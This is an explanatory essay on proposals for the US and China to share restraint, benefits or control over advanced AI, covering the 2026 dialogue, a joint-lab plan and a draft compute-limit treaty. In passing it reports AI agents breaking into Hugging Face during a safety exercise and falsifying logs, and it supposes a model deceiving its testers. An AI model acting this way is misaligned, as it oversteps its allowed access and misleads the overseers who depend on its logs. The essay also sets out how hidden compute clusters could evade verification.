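# Sharing power with China over advanced AI: the proposals, the objections and the historical record

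## What sharing power with China over AI would involve, and what has been agreed

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments are competing for first place. Some writers propose that they settle part of this competition by agreeing to share restraint, benefits or control. Others object that the Chinese Communist Party would keep such an agreement only while it added to the party's power, or that democracies should secure a lead before they bargain. China is a party-state, in which one party directs the government, the army and the courts, and no free election can remove it.

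Power-sharing, in the strict sense, guarantees each rival a part in controlling something that neither then controls alone. Here, the rivals would share control of advanced AI or the gains from it. Much of the dispute is about future superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. The Trump administration has recently begun using "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI of every kind, so "SI" in the American statements on the 2026 talks just means AI.

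### Four levels of agreement

People use "sharing" or "cooperation" for arrangements as different as a telephone line and a jointly run laboratory. It helps to sort them by what each government gives up.

1. Exchanging information. Each government tells the other something and stays free to act as it likes. One example is a warning that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) has escaped from a test and is breaking into computers in the other country.
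2. Agreeing limits. Each government gives up some specified action but goes on developing its own systems. The two might set a ceiling on the computing power that either may spend on training a single model.
3. Sharing benefits. One state gives the other access to AI systems, computing power or income from AI, and keeps development in its own hands. A fixed share of the revenue from American AI systems would be a case.
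4. Sharing control. Neither government can take certain decisions without the other, as in a joint laboratory whose largest training runs need the consent of both.

Only shared control is power-sharing in the full sense. Sharing revenue gives the recipient money but no say in decisions, and the giver can stop paying.

The levels also differ in how much harm a broken promise can do. A government that conceals an incident leaves its rival uninformed, but one that secretly exceeds a limit may gain a decisive advantage before the other can respond, which arms controllers call breakout. Verification, which lets each side check that the other is complying, is therefore far more necessary for limits than for a warning channel.

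### Why a bargain that suits both sides can fail

The two governments may fail to reach an agreement that both would prefer to an unrestrained contest if one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. They developed the idea to explain why states fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would have.

In a simple example, two rivals, Ahead and Behind, dispute a prize that yields 100 this year and 100 next year. They can divide it or fight over it. Whoever wins a fight takes everything from then on, but fighting destroys a tenth of the value. Ahead would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight this year, but Behind would have an 80 per cent chance next year.

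If they fight now, 180 of the 200 will survive, so Ahead can expect 144 (80 per cent of 180) and Behind 36. A peaceful division of 150 to 50 would leave both better off. But Ahead can collect at most 100 this year, so the division depends on Behind handing over 50 next year. By then Behind could fight for that year's prize and expect 72, which is 80 per cent of the 90 that would survive. It will not settle for less, so Ahead can count on at most 28 next year.

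| | Ahead | Behind |
|---|---|---|
| Fight this year | 144 | 36 |
| A division both prefer to fighting | 150 | 50 |
| The best peaceful result Ahead can count on | 128 | 72 |

Since 128 is less than 144, Ahead fights now, which wastes 20. Nobody lies or misjudges the odds. Behind would gladly promise the 50, and might mean it at the time, but it has no way to commit itself to keeping the promise.

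In the case of AI, "fighting" can mean an all-out race, sabotage, or an embargo meant to settle the matter while the lead lasts, rather than war. It is also unclear which country should expect to lose ground. If China is catching up, the United States is losing its advantage and has reason to act early. If AI systems soon take over much of the work of AI research, the leader may pull away, and China's position would then be about to get worse. Both governments could believe at the same time that their own country will lose ground.

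The levels of agreement differ in how much they would help with this problem. Exchanging information would not help, because the example already assumes that both rivals know everything. Limits could help by slowing the shift in strength, if each side can see that the other is keeping them. A promise of future benefits would not help, because it is the same promise that Behind could not make believable. Shared control would solve the problem if next year's 50 were held where Behind could not seize it, but whether any institution could hold AI in that way is one of the main points in dispute. A democracy that expected to be stronger next year would face the same temptation as a party-state, so anyone who thinks party-states are worse partners needs a further argument.

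### Compute, and the size of the American lead

Proposed agreements to limit AI usually limit compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which are physical objects, and few factories can make the most advanced ones. The chips run by the thousand in data centres that use a noticeably large amount of electricity. Because chipmakers publish how fast their chips run, the compute used in a training run can be estimated by multiplication. For example, ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, carry out about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

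A trained model, by contrast, is a file that anyone with access can copy, and a better training method is an idea, which spreads even more easily. So a count of chips measures a country's capacity to build AI but is only a rough guide to how good its AI is. Chip ownership can also mislead, because a company can rent chips in another country. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

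The American government's latest estimate of how far China trails in chips comes from Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who has led much of the AI diplomacy with Beijing. He said on 20 November that China was trying to build its own range of chips and was "probably many years behind", The Straits Times reports. The estimate is imprecise, and Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy when he gave it. He also said that few Chinese orders had come in for the H200, the most advanced chip that China may buy under American licence, which the American company Nvidia ranks below its best. The small number of orders casts some doubt on a wide gap. If Chinese chips are that far behind, someone in China is accepting much worse performance to be independent of American suppliers, which is possible but unlikely behaviour for ordinary customers.

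The gap in AI as a whole looks smaller. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says the United States has an advantage but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. McGuire and Bessent may both be right, since good methods and rented or imported chips can keep a country's models close to the best while its own chip industry trails. Neither man gave the lead in months, the usual unit. But the commitment problem depends more on beliefs about the future than on today's margin, and McGuire's description closely fits the example of a challenger that expects to be stronger later and a leader that knows it.

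### What the two governments agreed before the September summit

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took their first joint step on AI and weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This counts as an agreed limit because it rules out one use of AI, but neither government had claimed to want that use. The statement was not legally binding and included no way to verify compliance.

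During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and China's leader agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported Guo's 19 May statement in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. The agreement is at most a first step towards exchanging information.

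Before Xi's return visit in September, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said that AI would be a big topic at the summit but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Mint also quotes Xi as saying that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

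### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet on the results late on the 25th, and China published its list of eight outcomes a day later. The table shows the American wording, as given in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), beside the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

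| | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not among the eight outcomes |

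The texts match on substance but differ on the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry addressed the name separately, saying that it "respects the US side's wording". That reply is courteous but does not adopt the term. The name itself matters little, but the two governments gave different accounts of a simple point after the same meeting, which is a reason for caution about any understanding that relies on one side's word.

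Both the dialogue and the channel are for exchanging information. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what notice each side would give the other. Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested what might count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In one precedent, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson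 distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

Triolo also said that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on the threshold for telling each other, probably with technical staff assigned to the job. Even then, he said, how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Protecting that information seems the harder part, because a useful warning about an escaped agent may have to reveal what the agent can do, and a government in a race has reasons to keep that to itself.

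Alongside the eight outcomes, the Chinese text records that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Under it they would also exchange information, though the text does not connect the memorandum with AI.

### November: testing methods and military AI

Bessent described Washington's aims for the next round in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Exchanging test methods would demand more than sending alerts, because it would happen in ordinary times and require technical detail.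 Each government could still release whatever models it liked.

Six days later, the Commerce Department issued new chip rules, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

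A day later, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. This was the most far-reaching result of the talks, but VOA reports that neither government included it in a written statement afterwards. By 28 November, neither had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

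Bessent's words, as quoted by The Straits Times, leave the scope of the understanding unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. "Involved" is also unclear, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the limits are clear, and that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding is an agreed limit that is wider than the Lima statement but less firmly recorded.

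### Why none of this shares control

A simple test for shared control is whether either government can block a decision about AI that the other could previously take alone. The meetings have given neither government that power, and neither has a vote on what the other country's companies train or release. The two statements about weapons rely on each government to restrain itself and to judge whether it has done so.

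The steps also do not amount to sharing benefits. The licensed H200 sales come closest, because they give Chinese buyers access to American compute, but the buyers pay for the chips on terms that Washington sets and can change.

The United States has also ruled out going much further. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Xi is publicly warmer towards cooperation, but his statements support communication and coordination rather than joint control, and they do not offer the United States a say over Chinese AI.

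Observers disagree on whether the talks could achieve more. VOA reports that McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, while Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation. The presidents' next chance to agree on more is the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where The Straits Times expects them to hold their fourth meeting of the year.

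## The case for sharing control and benefits

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, propose that the United States and China set up an AI laboratory together and make it the best in the world. This goes well beyond anything the two governments have discussed. Goldstein and Salib argue for the laboratory by ruling out the alternatives, which are an all-out race, disarmament and a simple promise to share.

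### Why not race, disarm or promise

Goldstein and Salib think a race is dangerous even before anyone wins it. If the winner can expect unassailable military power, a government that falls behind has a strong incentive to attack while it still can. This is another form of the commitment problem, because the leader cannot commit to never using its future advantage.

Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a government might not attack in this case, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the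 Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. On their view, the danger is small today but would grow at the point when the leading country had the least reason to negotiate.

Goldstein and Salib think disarmament, the usual answer to an arms race, suits AI badly. A country that builds fewer nuclear missiles can spend the money on housing or health care. But frontier models, the most capable of their day, have both military and civilian uses, so a country that gave them up would also give up the medicine, science and wealth it expected from them. This is a good argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a delay, because a country that waits five years loses only five years of benefits. Treaties that cap AI development rely on that difference.

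One country's use of a model takes nothing away from another's, so the leader could send each new model to its rival and still use it. The rival would catch up at once, and neither could win by building a better one. Goldstein and Salib call this effectively free. That is true of making the copy, but sharing it would end the leader's advantage, and a leader that values its lead would see that as a loss.

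The rival also could not rely on a promise to keep sending models. A government could train a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one, and the recipient would have no easy way to know. Goldstein and Salib therefore want both countries to get their models from a joint laboratory. As long as that laboratory stays ahead of every other developer, each government knows it has the best model because it helped make that model.

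### The four features of the laboratory

The laboratory would begin as a merger of a leading American company and a leading Chinese one. Goldstein and Salib suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek and call the result "OpenSeek". Researchers from both countries would work side by side, so a discovery by one group would soon reach the other. Private companies try to stop such leaks, but they are useful between rivals who need to advance together. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), but pooling the trade secrets of two national champions would go much further than writing papers for publication.

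The second feature is funding. Both governments would put their AI investment into the laboratory and help it gather the largest stock of computing power in the world. Goldstein and Salib hope this would keep the laboratory ahead of any company or secret programme.

Third, the laboratory would train one base model and then make separate American and Chinese versions by fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. The two governments would not have to agree on a single set of answers about Taiwan.

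Finally, the two countries would split inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models, roughly equally. Equally capable models are of little use to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

Goldstein and Salib also expect the laboratory to be safer. Two racing governments would each fear losing the lead if they were cautious, so they would spend less on keeping AI under control. A joint laboratory could take its time if nobody else was close behind.

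### What an equal division of compute would cost

Suppose the United States has 11 units of inference compute and China has 1. To divide the total equally, the United States would have to hand over 5 units, or 45 per cent of its stock, leaving each country with 6. If it started with three times as much as China, it would hand over a third. Alternatively, the United States could keep its 11 units and let China take all new chips until it caught up. China would then need 10 more units, which would raise the combined stock from 12 to 22.

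The 11-to-1 ratio is only an illustration, but *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent. Any equal division would therefore require a very large transfer. Washington would also have to reverse the chip controls it tightened on 16 November.

Goldstein and Salib say that the laboratory would preserve the present balance of power. That is true if the balance means that neither country can destroy the other without being destroyed in turn. But their plan would overturn the present balance in compute, and the country that is ahead needs a reason to accept that.

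### The leader's reason to give up a lead

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China could bind themselves to share the results, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of all power and resources is worth more to a government than a 20 per cent chance of everything. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share.

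The argument depends on diminishing returns. As a rough illustration, if both governments value a share of the future at the square root of its size, a quarter is worth half as much to them as the whole. A government with an 80 per cent chance of winning everything would then accept any guaranteed share above 64 per cent, and its rival, with a 20 per cent chance, would accept anything above 4 per cent. Both would prefer any split that gives the leader between 64 and 96 per cent to competing, but the leader would reject an equal split.

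The result changes if the race itself might ruin both countries, through nuclear war or AI that escapes control. The last column of the table assumes a 15 per cent chance of such a disaster, and the chance of winning applies only if it doesn't happen.

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share it would accept if a race cannot ruin both | The same, with a 15 per cent risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|
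| 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 64 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 81 per cent | 59 per cent |

The square root and the 15 per cent are arbitrary choices, but the pattern would hold for most similar choices. Some sharing is easy to justify, while equal sharing is justified only if the race is close or the leader takes the risk of disaster seriously.

Goldstein and Salib accept much of this. In an earlier essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead may sensibly run, but two runners who start level should call the race off. They also acknowledge that each further step ahead may be worth more than the last, which would give a country that is already winning more reason to race. Their case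 for cooperation is therefore strongest when neither country has a lead.

Chris McGuire's judgement that China can still hope to catch up suggests that the two countries may be near parity in models, but they are far from it in compute. Under the laboratory proposal, the United States would have to contribute most in compute, where its lead is largest.

A rival's threats might give the leading country the reason to share that it otherwise lacks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out an argument in which China would sabotage an American bid for superintelligence and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The safest course would then be for both to advance slowly together. If that is right, the leading country gives up little by sharing, since its rival would never have let it use the lead. Goldstein and Salib do not rely on this argument, and they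 say it is hotly contested whether a country could disable its rival's AI without starting a full-scale war.

### A secret project beside the joint one

Each government would worry that the other was still racing in secret. Goldstein and Salib reply that the best models need large industrial facilities that are easy to spot. They add that the partners would only need to be confident that nobody had overtaken the laboratory, which would not require watching every developer.

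Large computing facilities can be split up, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a training run that needs 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which a government could spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Each centre would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already had capacity for more than 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each of these clusters if it already had the chips. Even if this cost 30 per cent more than a single site, a government set on cheating could afford it.

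The joint laboratory could make a secret project easier in three ways that Goldstein and Salib do not discuss. First, an equal division would supply the weaker partner with chips, and many chips that run models can also train them. Second, AI systems can help with the research that produces their successors, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so a government with half the inference compute could set thousands of copies of the joint model to work on a better one. Third, free copying would let the secret project start from the laboratory's latest model, so it would need only a small improvement to take the lead.

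The partners could run the model only in jointly guarded data centres, with neither government holding a copy. But then each government would depend on access that the other might cut off in a crisis, and the laboratory was supposed to prevent that dependence.

*AI 2040*, a 2026 proposal from AI Futures Project, recommends Plan A, in which Washington and Beijing would delay superintelligence until 2040 and rely on openness instead of a joint laboratory. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres that train frontier models would publish their designs, training methods and safety techniques, and several companies in several countries would reach comparable levels. If the deal broke down, each side could use kill switches or other means to destroy the computing power that the other had added under the deal. Publication would give both countries most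 of the benefits of a joint laboratory without a merger. However, a secret project could use the published work without sharing its own, and kill switches would not work on undeclared chips.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A would attract China by offering access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, and that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. The objection is stronger against the joint laboratory, which would also hand over compute.

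### Who decides when the partners disagree

In their earlier essay, Goldstein and Salib propose that the laboratory have two chief executives, one American and one Chinese. The two governments would have equal control and receive equal shares of the profit, paid as tax. Goldstein and Salib do not say how to break a tie.

Suppose a new model deceives its testers. The American executive wants to stop training, but the Chinese executive suspects a pretext. If stopping requires both to agree, neither country can halt a dangerous run alone. If either can stop training by objecting, either can halt work at the best laboratory in the world, and a government with a secret project would have a motive to do so. The separate American and Chinese versions would not settle this dispute, which is about the base model.

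Unequal votes avoid ties. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines how they worked in Intelsat, which the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to own the global communications satellite system. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work.) Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system. Under the first agreements, the United States began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. But for 14 kinds of important decision it needed a further 12.5 per cent, so it had to win over some Europeans. On budgets, contracts and a few other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so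 the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for ever. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

Intelsat is evidence that a leader will sometimes share control. The United States could have built the satellite system alone, and its partners had put no substantial pressure on it to share. New agreements capped the American vote at 40 per cent from 1973. But the United States shared control largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched its own system in 1971, which remained small. Armed forces also kept separate satellites, whereas the same AI model can serve a hospital and an army. Intelsat therefore supports the case for sharing among allies much better than the case for sharing with their common rival.

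Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), presented as unfinished work, turns the model into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries important to chipmaking, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invite China to join later, on the assumption that Washington would not accept it as a founder, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other founders together 15 per cent. Another 23 per cent would be for sale, and the last 10 per cent would go to all countries that stop training their own frontier models.

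Votes would depend on ownership. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would also hold separate pieces of the encrypted model and kill switches for the data centres, so that the United States could not simply seize the project after it succeeded.

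These are serious checks on American power, but China would hold none of them. Even if it bought the whole 23 per cent, the founders would have a combined 67 per cent, just over two-thirds, and could outvote it on everything if they agreed. The plan therefore shares control among the founders but mainly offers China a share of the benefits.

Other consortium plans leave China out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a partnership between the United States and its allies, and the *Blueprint* proposes one among countries that lead neither camp. Rendall and colleagues add that any international monopoly on advanced AI would meet some of the obstacles that defeated the atomic energy plans of 1946.

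### Sharing benefits while keeping control

A country that leads in AI may refuse to share decisions but still share benefits to avoid war. Scher and Thiergart describe such a bargain in one of several imagined futures. In this one, an American company has built AI that can do almost all remote work, the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The governments agree that American development will proceed slowly. Inspectors look mostly at the United States because China has little compute. In exchange for agreeing, China might receive the previous generation of American models or a direct share of the income from American growth.

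The leader gives up far less under this arrangement than under the joint laboratory, because the United States would keep its chips, its newest models and every decision about them. China would get some protection from the inspections and some wealth from the payments. Its position would still be fragile if the Americans later sped up, since they could stop the payments at any time. Older models would be a more lasting benefit if China received the files themselves, because nobody can take back a copy. But their value depends on the pace of progress. A model that is one generation old may be nearly as good as the newest today and far worse once AI does most AI research.

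Forethought's 2026 draft proposes a similar exchange for countries that stay outside its project but stop training frontier models. They would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the reserved 10 per cent. Half of the 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so if every country qualified it would own less than 1 per cent of the project. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. A government that believes it can catch up seems unlikely to accept so little. Friedman expects Beijing to regard any deal that keeps a decisive American advantage as containment.

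Safety research may be the easiest benefit to share, because sharing it requires no joint laboratory or division of chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country gains if its rival loses control of an AI system, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. They note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government would still have to choose what to share, since a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

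## The case for agreed limits without shared control

Many supporters of cooperation with China think each country should hold back its own developers, because AI that escapes human control would threaten whoever built it. The two governments would only have to agree on what neither of them will build. These supporters do not want a joint laboratory or payments to a rival.

### Restraint as self-interest

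Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue for American restraint in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). They start from the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would let its owner overpower any other state. Like Goldstein and Salib, they warn that this would tempt the country falling behind to attack first. If the United States finished anyway, its hastily built system would be stronger than any army, and failing to control it would be catastrophic. Even if the system obeyed, the few people giving it orders would be stronger than Congress, the courts and the American armed forces.

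The argument about the danger to Congress and the courts applies less to a party-state like China. China's leaders might still fear that an official or a general would use advanced AI against them. But Katzke and Futerman write about American democracy, so their case for Chinese restraint rests mostly on the risks of war and loss of control.

They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing, regardless of what the other does. The table assigns invented values to one country's outcomes.

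| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if winning is dangerous even for the winner | 3 | 1 |
| Race, if the winner can safely control the result | 5 | 1 |

If winning is dangerous, a government should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If racing is worse still, worth 2 against a restrained rival and 0.5 against a racing one, a 20 per cent chance that the rival will hold back is enough. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that states will tolerate less reliable checks when the consequences of a race are worse. But if a government believes the winner can safely control superintelligence, racing is its better choice however much it trusts its rival, and only penalties or early detection could hold an agreement together.

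Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for limits on AI, thinks the United States and China would each refuse to allow AGI that nobody can control, even without a treaty. When asked what evidence about China would make him support a race by the democracies instead, he replied that neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party gains anything by letting a company build such a system, because both would lose their power. In his view, once they had prevented it at home, they would share an interest in preventing it everywhere else, and an agreement would follow.

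Neither government has stopped. Tegmark thinks this is because leaders have not yet understood the risk, and he blames a well-funded campaign to persuade them that developers will learn to control AGI in time. This makes his theory hard to test, because he can attribute any amount of racing to ignorance. Leaders may also understand the warnings and disagree with them. A government that trusted its own engineers to control AGI, but not its rival's, would have a reason to hurry.

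### The draft superintelligence agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a treaty of fifteen articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Any country could join, but at first only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits.

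The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
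| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

In the earlier example, 10,000 chips running for 100 days would do 35 times as much computation as the main ceiling allows. Even training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models.

The rule for medium-sized runs introduces some shared control, because each government could block training that the other could previously allow alone. But the governments would have no common project to run, and disagreement would do less damage than in a joint laboratory. If the inspectors could not agree, nobody would train the model, which fits the agreement's purpose of preventing dangerous training.

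Every member would have 120 days to move its AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check that the limits are being followed. The rule covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Large sites would need continuous monitoring, because 100,000 H100s would pass the main ceiling in under three hours. Sixteen would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, since under Scher and colleagues' own timetable the authorities would register the smallest of these clusters only in the second year.

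A ceiling on computation would not work for long by itself, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run small enough to escape monitoring could match one that reaches the ceiling today. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, suggests that efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year if one also counts better data and later refinements, which would cut the time to two years.

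The draft therefore also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods of spreading training across many sites to avoid detection, and improvements in AI chips or their manufacture. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Each country would penalise violations, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and could place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But millions of people know the basics, and a small group with a new idea that needed few chips would be much harder to find.

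A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but to do so it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. If anyone tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage the project and, as a last resort, attack it. Other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. The Council could order an inspection of a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. The two countries would have to rely heavily on their own intelligence services to watch each other.

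Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist, and they sketch a hypothetical six-stage route. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. Next they would open secure channels, describe their most consequential systems to each other once a year and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them before putting the full agreement into force. In the fifth stage, researchers would work out how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades, and in the sixth the world would build it. The dialogue and incident channel of 2026 cover a small part of the first two stages.

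### What its authors concede

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American technological lead and many useful AI systems. Inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. They also concede that centralising chips and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government. They reply that the present course is more dangerous in this respect too, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That could happen only if the superintelligence obeyed its owners, and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to build one that would. Their reply may persuade people who are more optimistic about keeping a superintelligence under control.

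The draft is also somewhat dated. It concentrates on training because the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could, an agreement would need more invasive controls on running them. IFP reports that Anthropic's models have since worked on an open problem in AI safety and achieved a 97 per cent improvement, against 23 per cent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. That is one experiment by a company that sells the models, but a treaty signed now would probably need stricter rules on running models than the draft contains.

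### Limits that wait for the danger

An opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposes a milder treaty that would restrict development only when models came close to threatening the world. A network of AI safety institutes that includes China would judge when models had reached that point. Governments would enforce its decisions by controlling computing power on equal terms, replacing today's one-sided American restrictions. Neither the United States nor China would have to fear regulating alone, and they would not have to agree in advance on when AGI will arrive.

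Such a treaty would be easier to sign, because at first the signatories would give up almost nothing. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the limits might take effect only after someone had built a dangerous system.

Many people in the industry now want at least the ability to slow down. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,324 signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Willison, 2026). Automated development here means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who published his own plan for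 pacing in September. OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter too, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.
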